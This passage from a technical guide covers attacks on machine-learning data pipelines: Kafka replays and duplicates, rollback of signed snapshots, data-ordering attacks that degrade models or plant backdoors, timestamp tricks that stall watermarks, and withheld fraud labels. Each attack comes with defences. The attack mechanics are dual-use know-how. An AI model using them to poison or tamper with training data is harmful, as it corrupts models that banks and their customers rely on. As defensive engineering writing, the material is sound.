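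Readers also have to be configured to avoid duplicates. By default, a Kafka reader also receives records from transactions that the sender cancelled. If the sender repeats those records in a new transaction, a training job with the default setting learns from both copies. The setting "read_committed" prevents this.

A model's weights are usually stored outside Kafka, so Kafka's exactly-once guarantee doesn't cover them. When output goes to an outside system, Apache Kafka's documentation recommends storing the reading position, or offset, in the same place as the output. For an online learner, this means saving the offset in the same file as the weights. If the learner saves its weights at 12:00 and its offset at 12:05, a crash at 12:06 makes it skip five minutes of data. If it saves the offset at 12:00 and the weights at 12:05, the same crash makes it learn five minutes of data twice.

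None of this protects against a hostile broker. Kafka's design assumes that machines may crash and recover, but not that they give false answers.

### At-least-once delivery at ShareChat

*Real-time Event Joining in Practice With Kafka and Flink* (Saket, Chandela and Kalim, 2024) describes a pipeline that accepts duplicates and removes them at the end. ShareChat, a social media platform with over 180 million monthly users, joins records of what each user saw with records of what the user liked or shared. It continually updates its recommendation model with the resulting examples. The company replaced Google Pub/Sub with Kafka and joined the records in Apache Flink, an open-source stream processor.

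The engineers decided that the benefits of exactly-once delivery didn't justify its complexity. They chose at-least-once delivery and added a step to the training job to remove duplicates. This made the job idempotent, meaning receiving a record twice has the same effect as receiving it once.

Removing duplicates just before training makes sense because it can catch copies from every earlier stage, including some that Kafka would accept as new. It doesn't protect live inputs such as payment counts, which don't pass through the training job. Saket and colleagues don't describe how the step identifies duplicates or how long it keeps a record of earlier items to compare against. Whether it would stop a deliberate replay depends on both.

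The same pipeline has to keep each user's events in order. Previously, the engineers used locks to stop two training machines from updating one user's embedding at the same time. Now Flink sends all of a user's events to the same Kafka partition, and one fixed machine reads that partition. The assignment must not change while the system runs, or events from one user could reach two machines.

### The cost of remembering identifiers

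To recognise a duplicate, a pipeline needs an identifier that stays the same when a record arrives again, such as a transaction number from the shop's terminal. A number that the pipeline assigns on arrival doesn't work, because each copy gets a new one. A pipeline that uses a hash of the content can wrongly merge two real purchases, such as two identical coffees bought in the same minute, if no other field distinguishes them.

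To detect duplicates, the pipeline has to store the identifiers of records it has already received. At 10,000 records a second, it receives 864 million records in 24 hours. At 16 bytes each, their identifiers take up about 13.8 GB, not counting the overhead of a searchable table.

A Bloom filter needs much less memory because it doesn't store the identifiers. It is a long row of bits, all zero at first. For each record, the pipeline computes several positions from the identifier, typically seven for an error rate of 1%, and sets the bits there to one. When another record arrives, the pipeline checks the bits at that record's positions. If any bit is still zero, the record is certainly new. If all are one, the pipeline has probably seen the record before, but other records may have set those bits.

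For *n* identifiers and a share *p* of such false alarms, the filter needs

bits = *n* × ln(1/*p*) / (ln 2)²

With 864 million identifiers and *p* = 1%, the filter needs about 8.3 billion bits, or 1 GB. Once full, it wrongly drops about 1% of genuine records, or 100 a second in this example. The losses are roughly random, so they will hardly affect a model that learns from billions of clicks, but they might matter to a bank with only a few hundred fraud reports a day.

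A Bloom filter also can't delete individual records. If the pipeline empties it every midnight, a copy of a payment from 23:59 can get through at 00:01. Pipelines usually avoid this by keeping a separate filter for each hour and deleting the oldest. But any of the 25 filters can produce a false alarm, so each has to be more accurate. Keeping the combined false alarm rate at 1% takes about 1.8 GB.

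To avoid losing records to false alarms, the pipeline can keep the full list of identifiers on disk and check it only when the filter returns a match. It then needs about 100 disk lookups a second, plus one for each real duplicate, instead of 10,000.

A record replayed after 25 hours gets past either method, because the original is no longer in memory by then. The pipeline can close this gap by rejecting every record whose event time is more than 24 hours old or in the future, since the original of any replay that passes this check is still in memory. This works only if the sender signs the event time along with the record, so that nobody can change it undetected. The age limit also rejects genuine records that arrive more than a day late.

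Removing duplicates can let an attacker block genuine records. If the pipeline keeps whichever copy arrives first, an attacker who can guess the next transaction number can send a false record with that number before the real one arrives, and the pipeline will drop the genuine payment as a duplicate. The identifier used to detect duplicates should include the sender's verified identity, so that a record from one shop can't displace a record from another.

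### Files loaded twice and overlapping backfills

Retrying a periodic import can duplicate a whole batch of data. Suppose a nightly job adds 207,000 payments to a table and crashes before reporting success. The scheduler runs it again, and the table now contains that night's payments twice. Their share of a 30-day training set rises from 3.3% to 6.5%, and any forged payments among them also appear twice.

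A batch identifier makes it harmless to load the same batch twice. The job names each load after the data it contains, such as "payments, 4 March", rather than the time the job runs. It then replaces any rows the table already holds under that name instead of adding to them. If replacing is impractical, the job can write the identifier in the same transaction as the rows and refuse any load whose identifier is already recorded.

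With replacement, an attacker could overwrite good data by submitting an altered file under an old name. If the job also records each file's hash, it can ignore an identical file and hold a changed one for a person to approve.

A backfill, the deliberate reloading of old data, often overlaps with existing data. After a fault on 10 and 11 March, a team might reload payments from 9 to 12 March to be safe, duplicating two good days. Replacing whole days avoids this, provided that both loads start each day at the same moment. If the original load used local time and the archive uses UTC, payments near midnight can appear under two dates. Storing each payment under its transaction number prevents these duplicates, because the second copy overwrites the first.

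The 24-hour checks designed for live records also don't work for backfills. A pipeline with an age limit rejects the entire backfill, while one without a limit accepts every old record as new. Backfills therefore need a separate route into storage that only authorised staff can use, because an attacker could otherwise label a replay as a backfill.

### Old snapshots served as current

A supplier's file from last month still has a valid signature and still matches its hash. If an attacker serves it in place of today's file, a shop that the supplier has since flagged for fraud appears unflagged.

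Software updates face the same problem, since an attacker may want a computer to install an old version with a known flaw. The Update Framework, a specification that grew out of work begun in 2009, addresses it with signed version numbers and expiry dates. A data import can use the same checks, although the framework wasn't designed for training data. The Update Framework's *Security* defines the attacks in the table below, which applies them to a bank importing a merchant directory.

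| Attack | What the bank receives | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Version 380, after it has already accepted 412 | Reject any version lower than the last one accepted |
| Freeze | Version 412 again, night after night | Reject files past their signed expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | Today's merchants with last month's risk scores | Check every file against one signed list of current versions |
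| Fast-forward | Version 9,000,000, which makes the genuine 413 look old | Replace the stolen key and delete the stored version number |

In the specification, the client records the time the update starts and downloads a small signed file that identifies the latest snapshot. It checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date, in that order, and saves the file to permanent storage. It then checks the list of files in a similar way and compares each download with its signed hash.

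Permanent storage matters because a machine that has lost its record of version 412 will accept version 380 if that older version hasn't expired. This can easily happen in data pipelines that start each job on a fresh virtual machine.

If the version number hasn't changed, the written procedure ends without an error before checking the expiry date. That is reasonable for software, which may go weeks without an update. An unchanged version is suspicious in a nightly feed, so a team adapting the procedure for one should make the import check the expiry date in that case too.

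The expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide new data. If the supplier's signature on each nightly file expires after 36 hours, a frozen feed sets off an alarm by the second missed night. A monthly file needs an expiry date at least a month away, so an attacker could freeze the feed for a month. The Update Framework solves this with the small file that names the latest snapshot, which an automated process can re-sign every day even when the data hasn't changed. The key for this file has to stay online, but a thief who stole only that key could hide new versions without being able to forge data.

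An attacker who controls the connection can still block the download altogether. The checks ensure that the bank notices.

### Numbering each sender's records

Version numbers suit whole files, but in a stream each sender can number its own records and sign each number together with the record's content. For example, a card terminal would sign its identity, a sequence number, the event time and the payment. The pipeline stores the highest number it has accepted from each terminal and rejects any record from that terminal whose number isn't higher.

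This resembles Kafka's numbering, but the numbers don't restart with each session and an attacker can't assign a new one without the terminal's key. Storing a 16-byte identity and an 8-byte number for each of a million terminals takes 24 MB of memory, compared with 13.8 GB for a day's identifiers. A replay fails however late it arrives, and gaps in the numbers also reveal missing records.

Strict numbering would reject a genuine record that arrived after one with a higher number. To avoid this, the pipeline can also keep one bit for each of the last 1,024 numbers from each terminal and accept any number in that range that it hasn't yet seen. This raises the total to about 150 MB. A terminal that loses its counter in a repair needs a new key so that it can safely restart its count at 1.

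Numbering and signing each record protects against replays by other people but not by a dishonest sender. A merchant who controls the terminal can sign the same sale twice under different numbers. To guard against this, the pipeline has to compare the merchant's sales with an independent record, such as the card issuer's, or limit how much one merchant can influence the model.

### Attacks that change only the order

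Training can go wrong even if every record is genuine, current and present exactly once. Most training jobs divide their data into small batches of, say, 32 examples and change the weights after each batch, so the order of the examples can affect the result. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can disrupt training by controlling only this order.

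Their explanation starts from the effect of one epoch with learning rate *η*:

change in weights ≈ −*η* × (sum of all batches' gradients) + *η*² × (a term that depends on the order)

The sum is the same in any order. The other term arises because each batch is processed with weights that earlier batches have already changed. Random order keeps this term from consistently pushing the weights in a harmful direction, but an attacker can choose an order that makes it do so.

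The attacker needs a position inside the training system, such as malicious code in the storage software, the disk or the program that draws the samples, but doesn't need access to the model. During the first epoch, the attacker observes the data and trains a small substitute model on it. After that, the attacker ranks the examples by the substitute's error and delivers them in a chosen order, such as lowest error first.

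The table shows test accuracy on two datasets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of news articles, with 32 examples per batch. The ranges cover four ordering patterns.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Attacker reorders whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| The same, but with new batches drawn every epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
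| Attacker regroups examples into new batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Regrouping did by far the most damage, because it puts easy examples together and hard ones together, so that no batch resembles the whole dataset. The image models reached even these low scores only in the first epoch, while the attacker was still watching, and then fell to roughly random guessing. Drawing new batches every epoch almost eliminated the harm from reordering whole batches, but regrouping with one pattern still held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%.

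In another test, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only in the tenth epoch. With one pattern, accuracy was still about 3 points lower at epoch 100.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only unaltered images. The attacker works out how a poisoned image would change the model's weights, then searches the real images for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way. This attack can repeat or omit images, so it involves replay as well as reordering. In experiments with a flag-like pattern as the trigger, it succeeded on 91% of test images when the attacker had access to the model and 68% without access, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Those figures use different batch sizes. With 32 images per batch, the attacker without access succeeded on 56%. A trigger of nine white lines was much less effective, succeeding on 34% with access and 18% without, where random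 guessing would give about 10%.

### Later work on ordering

Later theory supports the claim that a hostile order slows learning, but suggests limits to what reordering can do. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses two training methods when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. For the problems it covers, the error eventually shrinks roughly as 1/*K*² over *K* epochs, so the model still converges. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that reordering real data is unlikely to steer a model to one exact set of weights, which is a harder goal than ruining the model or planting a backdoor.

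Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tested a much smaller intervention. They chose the first 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to push parts of the network towards permanent inactivity, and left the rest of the order unchanged. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack. Part of the difference may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run and ordering 50 images did less harm than ordering 20. The attacker also had full access to the model. The result is compatible with the earlier one because the attacker there controlled the order throughout training.

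Li and colleagues did far more damage by adding 200 artificial images. In most cases this left accuracy at about 86% to 88%, even though the training job shuffled all the data. Shuffling prevents an attacker from choosing the order but doesn't remove poisoned data.

### Who controls the order, and how shuffling helps

When an online learner trains on records as they arrive, outsiders can influence the training order. An ordinary user can't rearrange other people's records but can choose when to send their own. If the job trains on micro-batches and shuffles each one, a user can still choose which batch a record joins, but not its position within the batch. If a nightly job shuffles 30 days of stored data before training, the order of arrival hardly matters, and an ordering attack requires access to the training system.

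A team can get some of this protection in a stream by collecting finished examples in a buffer and drawing from it at random. In the running-mean example, 100 consecutive records, each 3 standard deviations too high, shift the mean by 1.9 standard deviations. If the same 100 records are mixed at random with 9,900 clean ones, the mean ends up only about 0.03 standard deviations too high on average. The buffer takes longer to fill when traffic is slow. A buffer of 10,000 records fills in one second at 10,000 records a second, but takes almost 70 minutes at the 2.4 payments a second of SCARFF's industrial partner.

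Shuffling also prevents an attacker from placing poisoned records at the end of training, when few clean records remain to counteract them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on poisoned examples and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero.

ShareChat needs each user's events in the right order to build correct examples, so a system like it should shuffle after the join but before dividing the examples into training batches. If it forms the batches first and then shuffles them, an attacker who sends 32 records in a row can fill a whole batch. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code on GitHub for both sequences and found about 10,800 files that shuffle first and 290 (2.6% of the total) that form batches first.

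The shuffle must also be unpredictable. Computers derive "random" orders from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the result. A data supplier who knows both could, in principle, arrange the rows of a file so that the shuffle puts them in a harmful order. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found machine learning software that takes its seed from a fixed text or the system clock. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions in a library. In tests with PyTorch, this slowed programs moderately, while continuous checks on the quality of the random numbers slowed them considerably.

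A simpler precaution is to draw the seed from the operating system's secure random source once the dataset is final. The team can store the seed with the finished model to repeat the training run exactly if they later suspect the data.

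## Delayed, withheld and misdated data

Shuffling removes the effect of arrival order, but only among records that reached the training store. A record that arrives too late or with the wrong timestamp may never get there. An attacker can exploit this without altering anyone else's data, either by slowing or blocking traffic, for example by flooding a region's connection, or by sending their own genuine-looking records with false event times. Congestion and badly set clocks cause the same problems by accident.

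### One record from the future

Most stream processors calculate the watermark, their estimate of how far the data is complete, like this:

watermark = latest event time seen − allowed lateness

Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* gives this rule, with one extra millisecond subtracted. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach in Spark and Kafka Streams. According to Nicora's *Absolutely Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Watermarks in Apache Flink*, most time-based operations in Flink silently drop late records, meaning those with an event time at or before the watermark.

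The rule uses the latest time seen, which a single record can set. For example, a bank might read payments from one log, count each card's payments in ten-minute blocks and allow ten minutes of lateness.

| Received | Event time on the record | Watermark afterwards | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | 11:59 | 11:49 | Counts the payment |
| 12:00 | 18:00 (false) | 17:50 | Closes every block up to 17:50 |
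| 12:01 | 12:01 | 17:50 | Drops the payment as late |
| 17:49 | 17:49 | 17:50 | Drops the payment as late |
| 17:51 | 17:51 | 17:50 | Counts the payment |

Legitimate payments are late for five hours and 50 minutes, and every card's count is zero during that time. A thief can therefore make a burst of purchases while the fraud model's input shows no recent activity on the card. If the bank builds training examples from the same blocks, the next model's training data will also lack that afternoon's payments.

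A watermark never moves back, so if a record with a false timestamp pushes it too far ahead, later records can't correct it. Restarting the job can clear the error because Flink doesn't save watermarks with the rest of its state, but the watermark will jump again if the job rereads the false record.

Wikimedia's *Avoid accepting Kafka messages with whacky timestamps* describes how a misdated record filled up disks. Kafka deletes old data in order, so a record dated far in the future at the front of the log stopped it from deleting anything behind it. On other days, events dated 2007 and 2015 appeared in the stream of recent wiki changes. Wikimedia doesn't attribute these cases to an attack, but notes that outsiders could submit events with any timestamp. Its main fix was to have its own server set the time.

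### Limiting the time a record can claim

Kafka can reject records whose timestamps are too far from the broker's clock. By default, according to Apache Kafka's *Topic Configs*, it rejects records dated more than one hour ahead. The default limit for old records is about 292 million years, so in effect Kafka accepts them all. Beyene, Vaidya and Ahmed, who proposed separate limits for past and future timestamps, point out that people have good reasons to replay old messages, while a future timestamp is always wrong. A common cause of future timestamps is a program that sends nanoseconds where Kafka expects milliseconds.

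The one-hour limit would stop the record stamped 18:00 but not one stamped 13:00, which would move the watermark to 12:50. An attacker who sends a record every minute, each stamped one hour ahead, keeps the watermark 50 minutes ahead of the clock, so every legitimate payment counts as late all day.

The limit on future times should therefore be shorter than the allowed lateness. With a limit of one minute, a false record received at 12:00 can move the watermark no further than 11:51, so genuine payments can still arrive up to nine minutes late instead of ten. However, the bank will also reject genuine payments from terminals whose clocks run more than a minute fast. Kafka rejects a whole batch if one record in it is out of range, so a gateway that batches payments from many shops should check the times first. Otherwise, one shop with a bad clock can block the other shops' payments.

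These limits apply only to Kafka's timestamp field. If the pipeline takes event time from elsewhere in the record, the program that reads the record has to make the same check.

The broker can also overwrite every timestamp with its own time. This prevents producers from setting false times, but the ferry payment made at 14:02 is then dated 20:30. Kafka's message format stores only one of the two times, so a team that wants both has to put the event time in the record's content.

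### One silent source

Kafka usually splits a stream into several logs, called partitions. Flink can calculate a watermark for each partition and use the lowest, which limits the effect of a false record. If the record stamped 18:00 reaches only one of 12 partitions, the other 11 keep the overall watermark near 11:50. The attacker needs a false record in every partition. If Kafka assigns payments to partitions by card number, that takes an average of about 37 records from randomly chosen cards.

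If the overall watermark is the lowest of the partitions' watermarks, it stops when any one partition stops receiving records. No block can then close, so someone who cuts off one region's traffic can stall the counts for every region.

In *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response...*, Mohale (2026) tested a system that looks for coordinated attacks on hospitals, utilities and transport. In a simulation with three such networks, Mohale cut off the utility's data for eight minutes. When the system used the lowest watermark across the networks, the detection delay grew by one second for every second of the outage. The system couldn't finish comparing events across networks, so it missed an intruder who was active in the hospital network.

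Mohale's remedy sets the watermark to the current time minus an average delay. For each network, the system finds the 95th percentile of how long recent events took to arrive, then averages these values across networks. In the test, the detection delay stayed at 1.52 seconds throughout the outage. The system raised provisional alerts from the data it had, then replaced them with corrected versions once the utility's records arrived.

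The result comes from one simulated outage, and the published procedure doesn't quite match it. The procedure issues a provisional alert only if at least 95% of the networks are reporting, but when one of the three isn't reporting, the share is 67%.

The average is also easy to manipulate. If slightly more than 5% of one network's recent records are backdated to look an hour old, that network's 95th percentile becomes an hour. With three networks, the watermark then falls 20 minutes behind. Mohale leaves such attacks to future work.

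Provisional results work for alerts, which the system can revise, but a training step based on an incomplete count is hard to undo in an online learner. A fraud pipeline could use provisional counts for live predictions and wait for the final counts before training.

### Idle timeouts and late records

Flink can handle a silent source with an idle timeout, which is off by default. If a partition receives nothing for a set period, such as one minute, Flink leaves it out of the calculation until it receives another record.

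The timeout can turn a delay into data loss. Suppose someone blocks one region's payments from 12:00 to 12:30. Without a timeout, all regions' counts stop for half an hour, but the pipeline loses nothing. With a one-minute timeout, the other regions continue, and by 12:30 the watermark is at 12:20. When the blocked payments arrive, the pipeline accepts those from the last 10 minutes and drops those from the first 20.

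An attacker can also get around the timeout by holding back a partition's traffic but releasing one old record every 50 seconds, which keeps the partition active while its watermark barely moves. The team therefore also needs an alarm for when the watermark falls too far behind the clock.

The timeout also weakens the protection against future dates. If the other partitions receive no records for a minute at night, the partition with the false record alone determines the watermark, which jumps ahead permanently. Flink can cause the problem itself by pausing a partition. An Apache Flink proposal describes how the timer keeps running during the pause, which can make waiting records late, and suggests a clock that stops during pauses.

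Pipelines can keep late records instead of dropping them. Confluent's *Handle Late-Arriving Data* describes an option in its hosted version of Flink that diverts late records to a separate table, so that a daily job can add them to the totals. The table is a view of the original log, so its records expire when the log's do. If the log keeps data for 24 hours, the team has 24 hours to merge the late records or copy them elsewhere.

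One job should produce both the on-time results and the late table. Nicora warns that two separate jobs can disagree about which records are late, because watermarks depend partly on when each job reads the data. A payment could then appear in both outputs or in neither.

A larger allowance for lateness reduces the number of late records but delays every result. Nicora suggests measuring how long records take to arrive and setting the allowance at a high percentile, such as the 99.5th. For a bank with 207,000 payments a day, that leaves about 1,000 late records. Many will come from ferries, market stalls and shops with poor connections, so the model will learn least about those places.

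Allowing more time for late data also takes more memory, because the pipeline has to keep every unfinished block. Esteves and colleagues report that this can slow down or crash stream processors. They also cite Google's ad billing, which accepts clicks that are days late because each lost click costs money.

### Labels that arrive too late

Because fraud reports and purchases can arrive days or weeks late, many pipelines label an example negative until a positive label arrives. At ShareChat, for instance, Saket and colleagues count a view without a like as negative. They describe holding views for a few minutes so that likes have time to arrive.

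Under this rule, a fraud without a report looks the same as a genuine payment. Anyone who can delay the report past the end of the wait can turn the fraud into a false negative, which teaches the model to accept similar payments. Keeping unmatched records on disk, as Monolith does, lets the pipeline match a late report but doesn't determine which label to use in the meantime.

The length of the wait determines how much such a delay matters. Suppose the time from fraud to report follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days. The table shows how many of 1,000 frauds have the right label when the wait ends.

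| Wait before labelling | Normal reports | Every report held back for three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95 | 0 |
| 7 days | 503 | 330 |
| 30 days | 950 | 933 |

An attacker who causes a three-day delay can remove every fraud from the training data if the pipeline waits only one day before training on payments. With a 30-day wait, the same delay hides only 17 more frauds than usual, but the newest payments the model learns from are a month old.

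Delaying fraud reports about one merchant is harder to notice than delaying all reports. If 10 of a petrol station's 200 payments were fraudulent and all 10 reports miss the deadline, the model learns a fraud rate of 0% there instead of 5%. This moves the station's payments down the ranking, whereas a general delay lowers the scores of all payments and may leave their ranking much the same.

Some pipelines record "no" at once and add a second example with "yes" when the report arrives. This works fairly well for rare outcomes. If 50 of 1,000 clicks lead to a purchase, the training data eventually contains 1,050 examples with 50 purchases, a rate of 4.8% instead of 5%. If 500 lead to a purchase, the rate is 33% instead of 50%. If the report never arrives, the "no" is not corrected.

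The alternative is a third label, "not yet known", which keeps the example out of training until the wait is over. The wait must apply to both fraudulent and genuine payments. If frauds entered training as soon as someone reported them and genuine payments only after 30 days, the newest month of data would contain only fraud.

The bank can detect withheld reports by comparing the number received so far with the usual number. If about 500 of a month's frauds have normally been reported after seven days, 330 is an obvious shortfall. The comparison is weaker for a single shop. A shop that normally has five reports will have none about 0.7% of the time by chance, so more than 30 of 5,000 such shops would look suspicious without any attack.

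### How much delay a learner can tolerate

If the labels are correct when they arrive, there is a mathematical limit to the harm that delay can do. Researchers measure this harm as regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen afterwards with all the data:

regret = Σ *f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>) − min<sub>x</sub> Σ *f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the model in use in round *t*, and *f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the loss that a model *x* would have in that round.

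Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, let an adversary choose how long the feedback from each round takes to arrive. The learner uses ordinary online gradient descent and applies each gradient when it gets it. They prove that

regret ≤ constant × *L* × √*D*

where *L* is the maximum size of a gradient and *D* is the sum of all delays, counted in rounds. A delay of 1 means that the feedback is there before the next round, so without any hold-ups *D* equals the number of rounds.

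The square root comes from a trade-off in choosing the learning rate, *η*. A late gradient was computed from an older version of the weights, and the harm depends on how far the weights have moved since then. Smaller steps reduce that distance but slow learning. Ignoring constant factors, the proof bounds the regret by 1/*η* + *ηL*²*D*, which is smallest when *η* = 1/(*L*√*D*).

For a stream of one million payments, the limit grows as follows, with *L* and the constant left out.

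| Delay | *D* | √*D* | √*D* per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Every label arrives 100 payments later | About 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A random 1% of labels arrive only at the end | About 5 billion | 71,000 | 0.07 |

Increasing the delay a hundredfold raises the limit only tenfold. Holding back 1% of labels to the end raises it about 70-fold, but this probably overstates the damage. For a related problem, *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) discusses avoiding this by having the learner ignore rounds with excessive delays. The limit then depends on the number of ignored rounds plus the square root of the remaining delay. For the last row, that would be roughly 10,000 + 1,000, or 11,000, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor.

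Delay does less harm when nobody is choosing the data to mislead the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones. According to *No Weighted-Regret Learning* (2021), if delays keep growing faster than the stream itself, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss per round never approaches that of the best fixed model.

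Quanrud and Khashabi's result assumes that the loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks. The result also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region and that the gradients don't exceed *L*. The learner doesn't need *D* in advance, because it can count the outstanding labels and lower its learning rate as the total grows.

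The proof assumes that feedback is late but true, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A pipeline that records "no" until a report arrives gives the learner a false label on time, which the proof doesn't cover. Leaving the example out until its label is known comes much closer to the proof's conditions.

### Imports that fail without an error

Periodic imports avoid the watermark problem. When Flink processes a complete batch, it can sort all the records by event time, so none is late. But the batch can be missing, incomplete or old, and the import may still report success.

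If a supplier's file hasn't fully arrived by 01:00, the job might find an empty folder and load nothing, load only the part that has arrived, or load yesterday's file again. Retraining then starts as usual, and the bank releases a model with today's date. One missing night is only 3.3% of a 30-day training set, so the model's test scores will hardly change. If the fault continues, the model falls another day behind every night.

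The rule for selecting records can also cause losses. Suppose a bank's nightly import runs at 01:00 and selects payments with the previous day's date. A payment made at 23:50 on 3 March that arrives at 02:00 on 4 March misses the first import, and the next import selects only payments dated 4 March, so the bank never loads it. An attacker only has to delay payments until after 01:00 to keep them out of the data. Selecting by arrival time avoids this, as does reloading the last few days each night and replacing the old rows.

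Three checks catch most failed imports, though each has a gap.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the file arrive by the expected time? | A missing file | An old or incomplete file that arrives on time |
| Is the row count normal for this day of the week? | A file cut off halfway | Yesterday's file, or the loss of one small region |
| Is the newest event recent? | Yesterday's file | An incomplete file that includes recent records |

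The row count should cover each region separately. A region with 4% of the bank's payments accounts for about 8,300 of the 207,000 rows, and if the nightly total normally varies by 10%, nobody will notice that the region is missing.

Judging a file's freshness by its newest event time has the same weakness as the watermark, since one record dated tomorrow makes an old file look fresh. Counting the records from the last few hours is safer, because in yesterday's file that count would be close to zero even if one record had a false date.

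A low row count can also be correct, for instance on a public holiday. If the supplier sends a signed row count with each file, the bank can tell a low-volume day from a partial load. The signed expiry dates that stop an attacker from serving old snapshots also let the bank detect files that are old by accident.

A job that never starts can't report its own failure, so a separate monitor should raise an alarm if it hasn't received a success message by a set time, such as 02:00.

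### How quickly each mode reveals a delay

A stream can reveal a blockage within seconds, but only if records normally arrive often. To set an alarm, the bank needs to know how long a gap can occur by chance. If records arrive at random at a steady rate, a gap of this length occurs about once a year:

gap = ln(records per year) / (records per second)

The table applies this to a bank with 2.4 payments a second, 4% of them from one region, and 100 fraud reports a day. It gives the time from the start of a complete blockage to the alarm.

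| What stops arriving | Stream | One-minute micro-batch | Nightly import |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 8 seconds | 1–2 minutes | Up to 24 hours |
| One region's payments | 2.6 minutes | 3–4 minutes | Up to 24 hours |
| All fraud reports | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | Up to 24 hours |

A stream can reveal a blockage in payment data about 10,000 times faster than a nightly import. For fraud reports, it is only about ten times faster, because several hours without a report are normal. A monthly import could take a month to reveal any of these blockages. Real traffic also drops at night, so an alarm for missing data should use a different expected rate for each hour.

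These alarms detect traffic that stops, but an attacker can instead delay every record by the same two days. This causes one gap at the start, after which records arrive at the usual rate. The bank can detect the delay by comparing each record's event time with its arrival time. Akidau and colleagues recommend monitoring how far the watermark lags behind the clock at each stage of a pipeline, since the first stage to fall behind shows where the problem is. Monitoring the median delay of recent records also helps, because a few false future dates can make the watermark look current but barely change the median.

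## Checking data as it arrives

Alarms for gaps and delays alert a team when data hasn't arrived. The team also needs to check who sent each record that does arrive, whether it has the right form, and whether the records look normal as a group. Teams usually run these checks in that order because the first two are quick and can reject a record before it takes up more computing time.

| Check | Stream | Micro-batch | Periodic import |
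|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sender's login, and a signature on each record | Sender's login, and one signature per batch | One signature on a list of all the files |
| Form | Each record alone | Each record, and duplicates within the batch | Every record, and links between complete tables |
| Statistics | Running totals of past records | A small sample every minute | The whole import, compared with earlier ones |

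### Who may write

Each sender, including the payment gateway, the dispute desk and every outside supplier, needs its own identity. If senders share a password, the operator can't block one without blocking them all, and nobody can tell afterwards which one sent the bad records.

According to Apache Kafka's *Security Model*, a newly installed Kafka broker accepts unencrypted connections from anyone and places no limits on what they do. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected broker carrying private messages between users and chatbots on two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. About 400,000 people had used the apps, and anyone with the link could read the messages until 19 September, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion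 apps* (2025) points out that finding the broker required only knowing how to look for unprotected services. Six days later, Malwarebytes reported on another open broker in *Video call app Huddle01 exposed 600K+ user logs* (2025).

Both cases concern strangers reading data, and there is no report that anyone wrote false records. But a Kafka broker with default settings also accepts writes from strangers. If a company trains its chatbot on conversations logged through such a broker, anyone who finds the broker can add conversations to the training data.

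Every sender with a valid login can write to every log unless the operator also turns on Kafka's permission checks. Once the checks are on, Kafka refuses any request that no rule allows, but one setting reverses this for logs that have no rules yet. Oracle's *Configuring Kafka ACLs* explains that Oracle's managed Kafka service starts with that setting on, so a new log is open to every user until someone writes a rule for it.

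A Kafka rule names a user, an action, a network address and a log. For the card example, four programs need very little access:

| Program | May write to | May read from |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway | Payments | Nothing |
| Dispute desk | Fraud reports | Nothing |
| Join | Labelled examples | Payments, fraud reports |
| Training job | Nothing | Labelled examples |

A thief who steals the gateway's password can then forge payments but can't label them. Permission to read also needs care, because a user with only read permissions on the log and on a group of readers can move that group's saved reading position, according to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*.

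All these rules depend on the broker verifying who is connecting. Kafka 4.1.0 and 4.1.1 failed to do so for logins that use a signed token. Those versions did not verify the signature by default, so anyone could write a token in any user's name. Apache Kafka's *CVE List* announced a fix in April 2026, but in October it added that brokers still skipped the check, without any warning, if their operators had not configured the address of the signing keys. An attacker who could reach such a broker could log in as an administrator. Newer versions refuse to start if the address is missing. A team can test its broker by sending it a token with a false signature, and should repeat the test after every upgrade.

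In a stream or a micro-batch pipeline, the broker verifies the login when a sender connects, so the check adds almost no work per record. In many periodic imports, the bank connects to the supplier instead, so it has to verify the supplier's server and restrict who can write to the folder where the files arrive.

### Signing the data itself

Encrypted transport protects a record between machines, but the broker stores it as plain bytes. Kafka is designed on the assumption that the people who run the broker can be trusted. According to Apache Kafka, anyone with access to the broker's machine can read every log, act as any user and rewrite the permissions. Kafka has no built-in audit trail that would reveal tampering. It also doesn't attach the sender's verified identity to each record, so a training job that reads a payment record a month later can't determine who wrote it.

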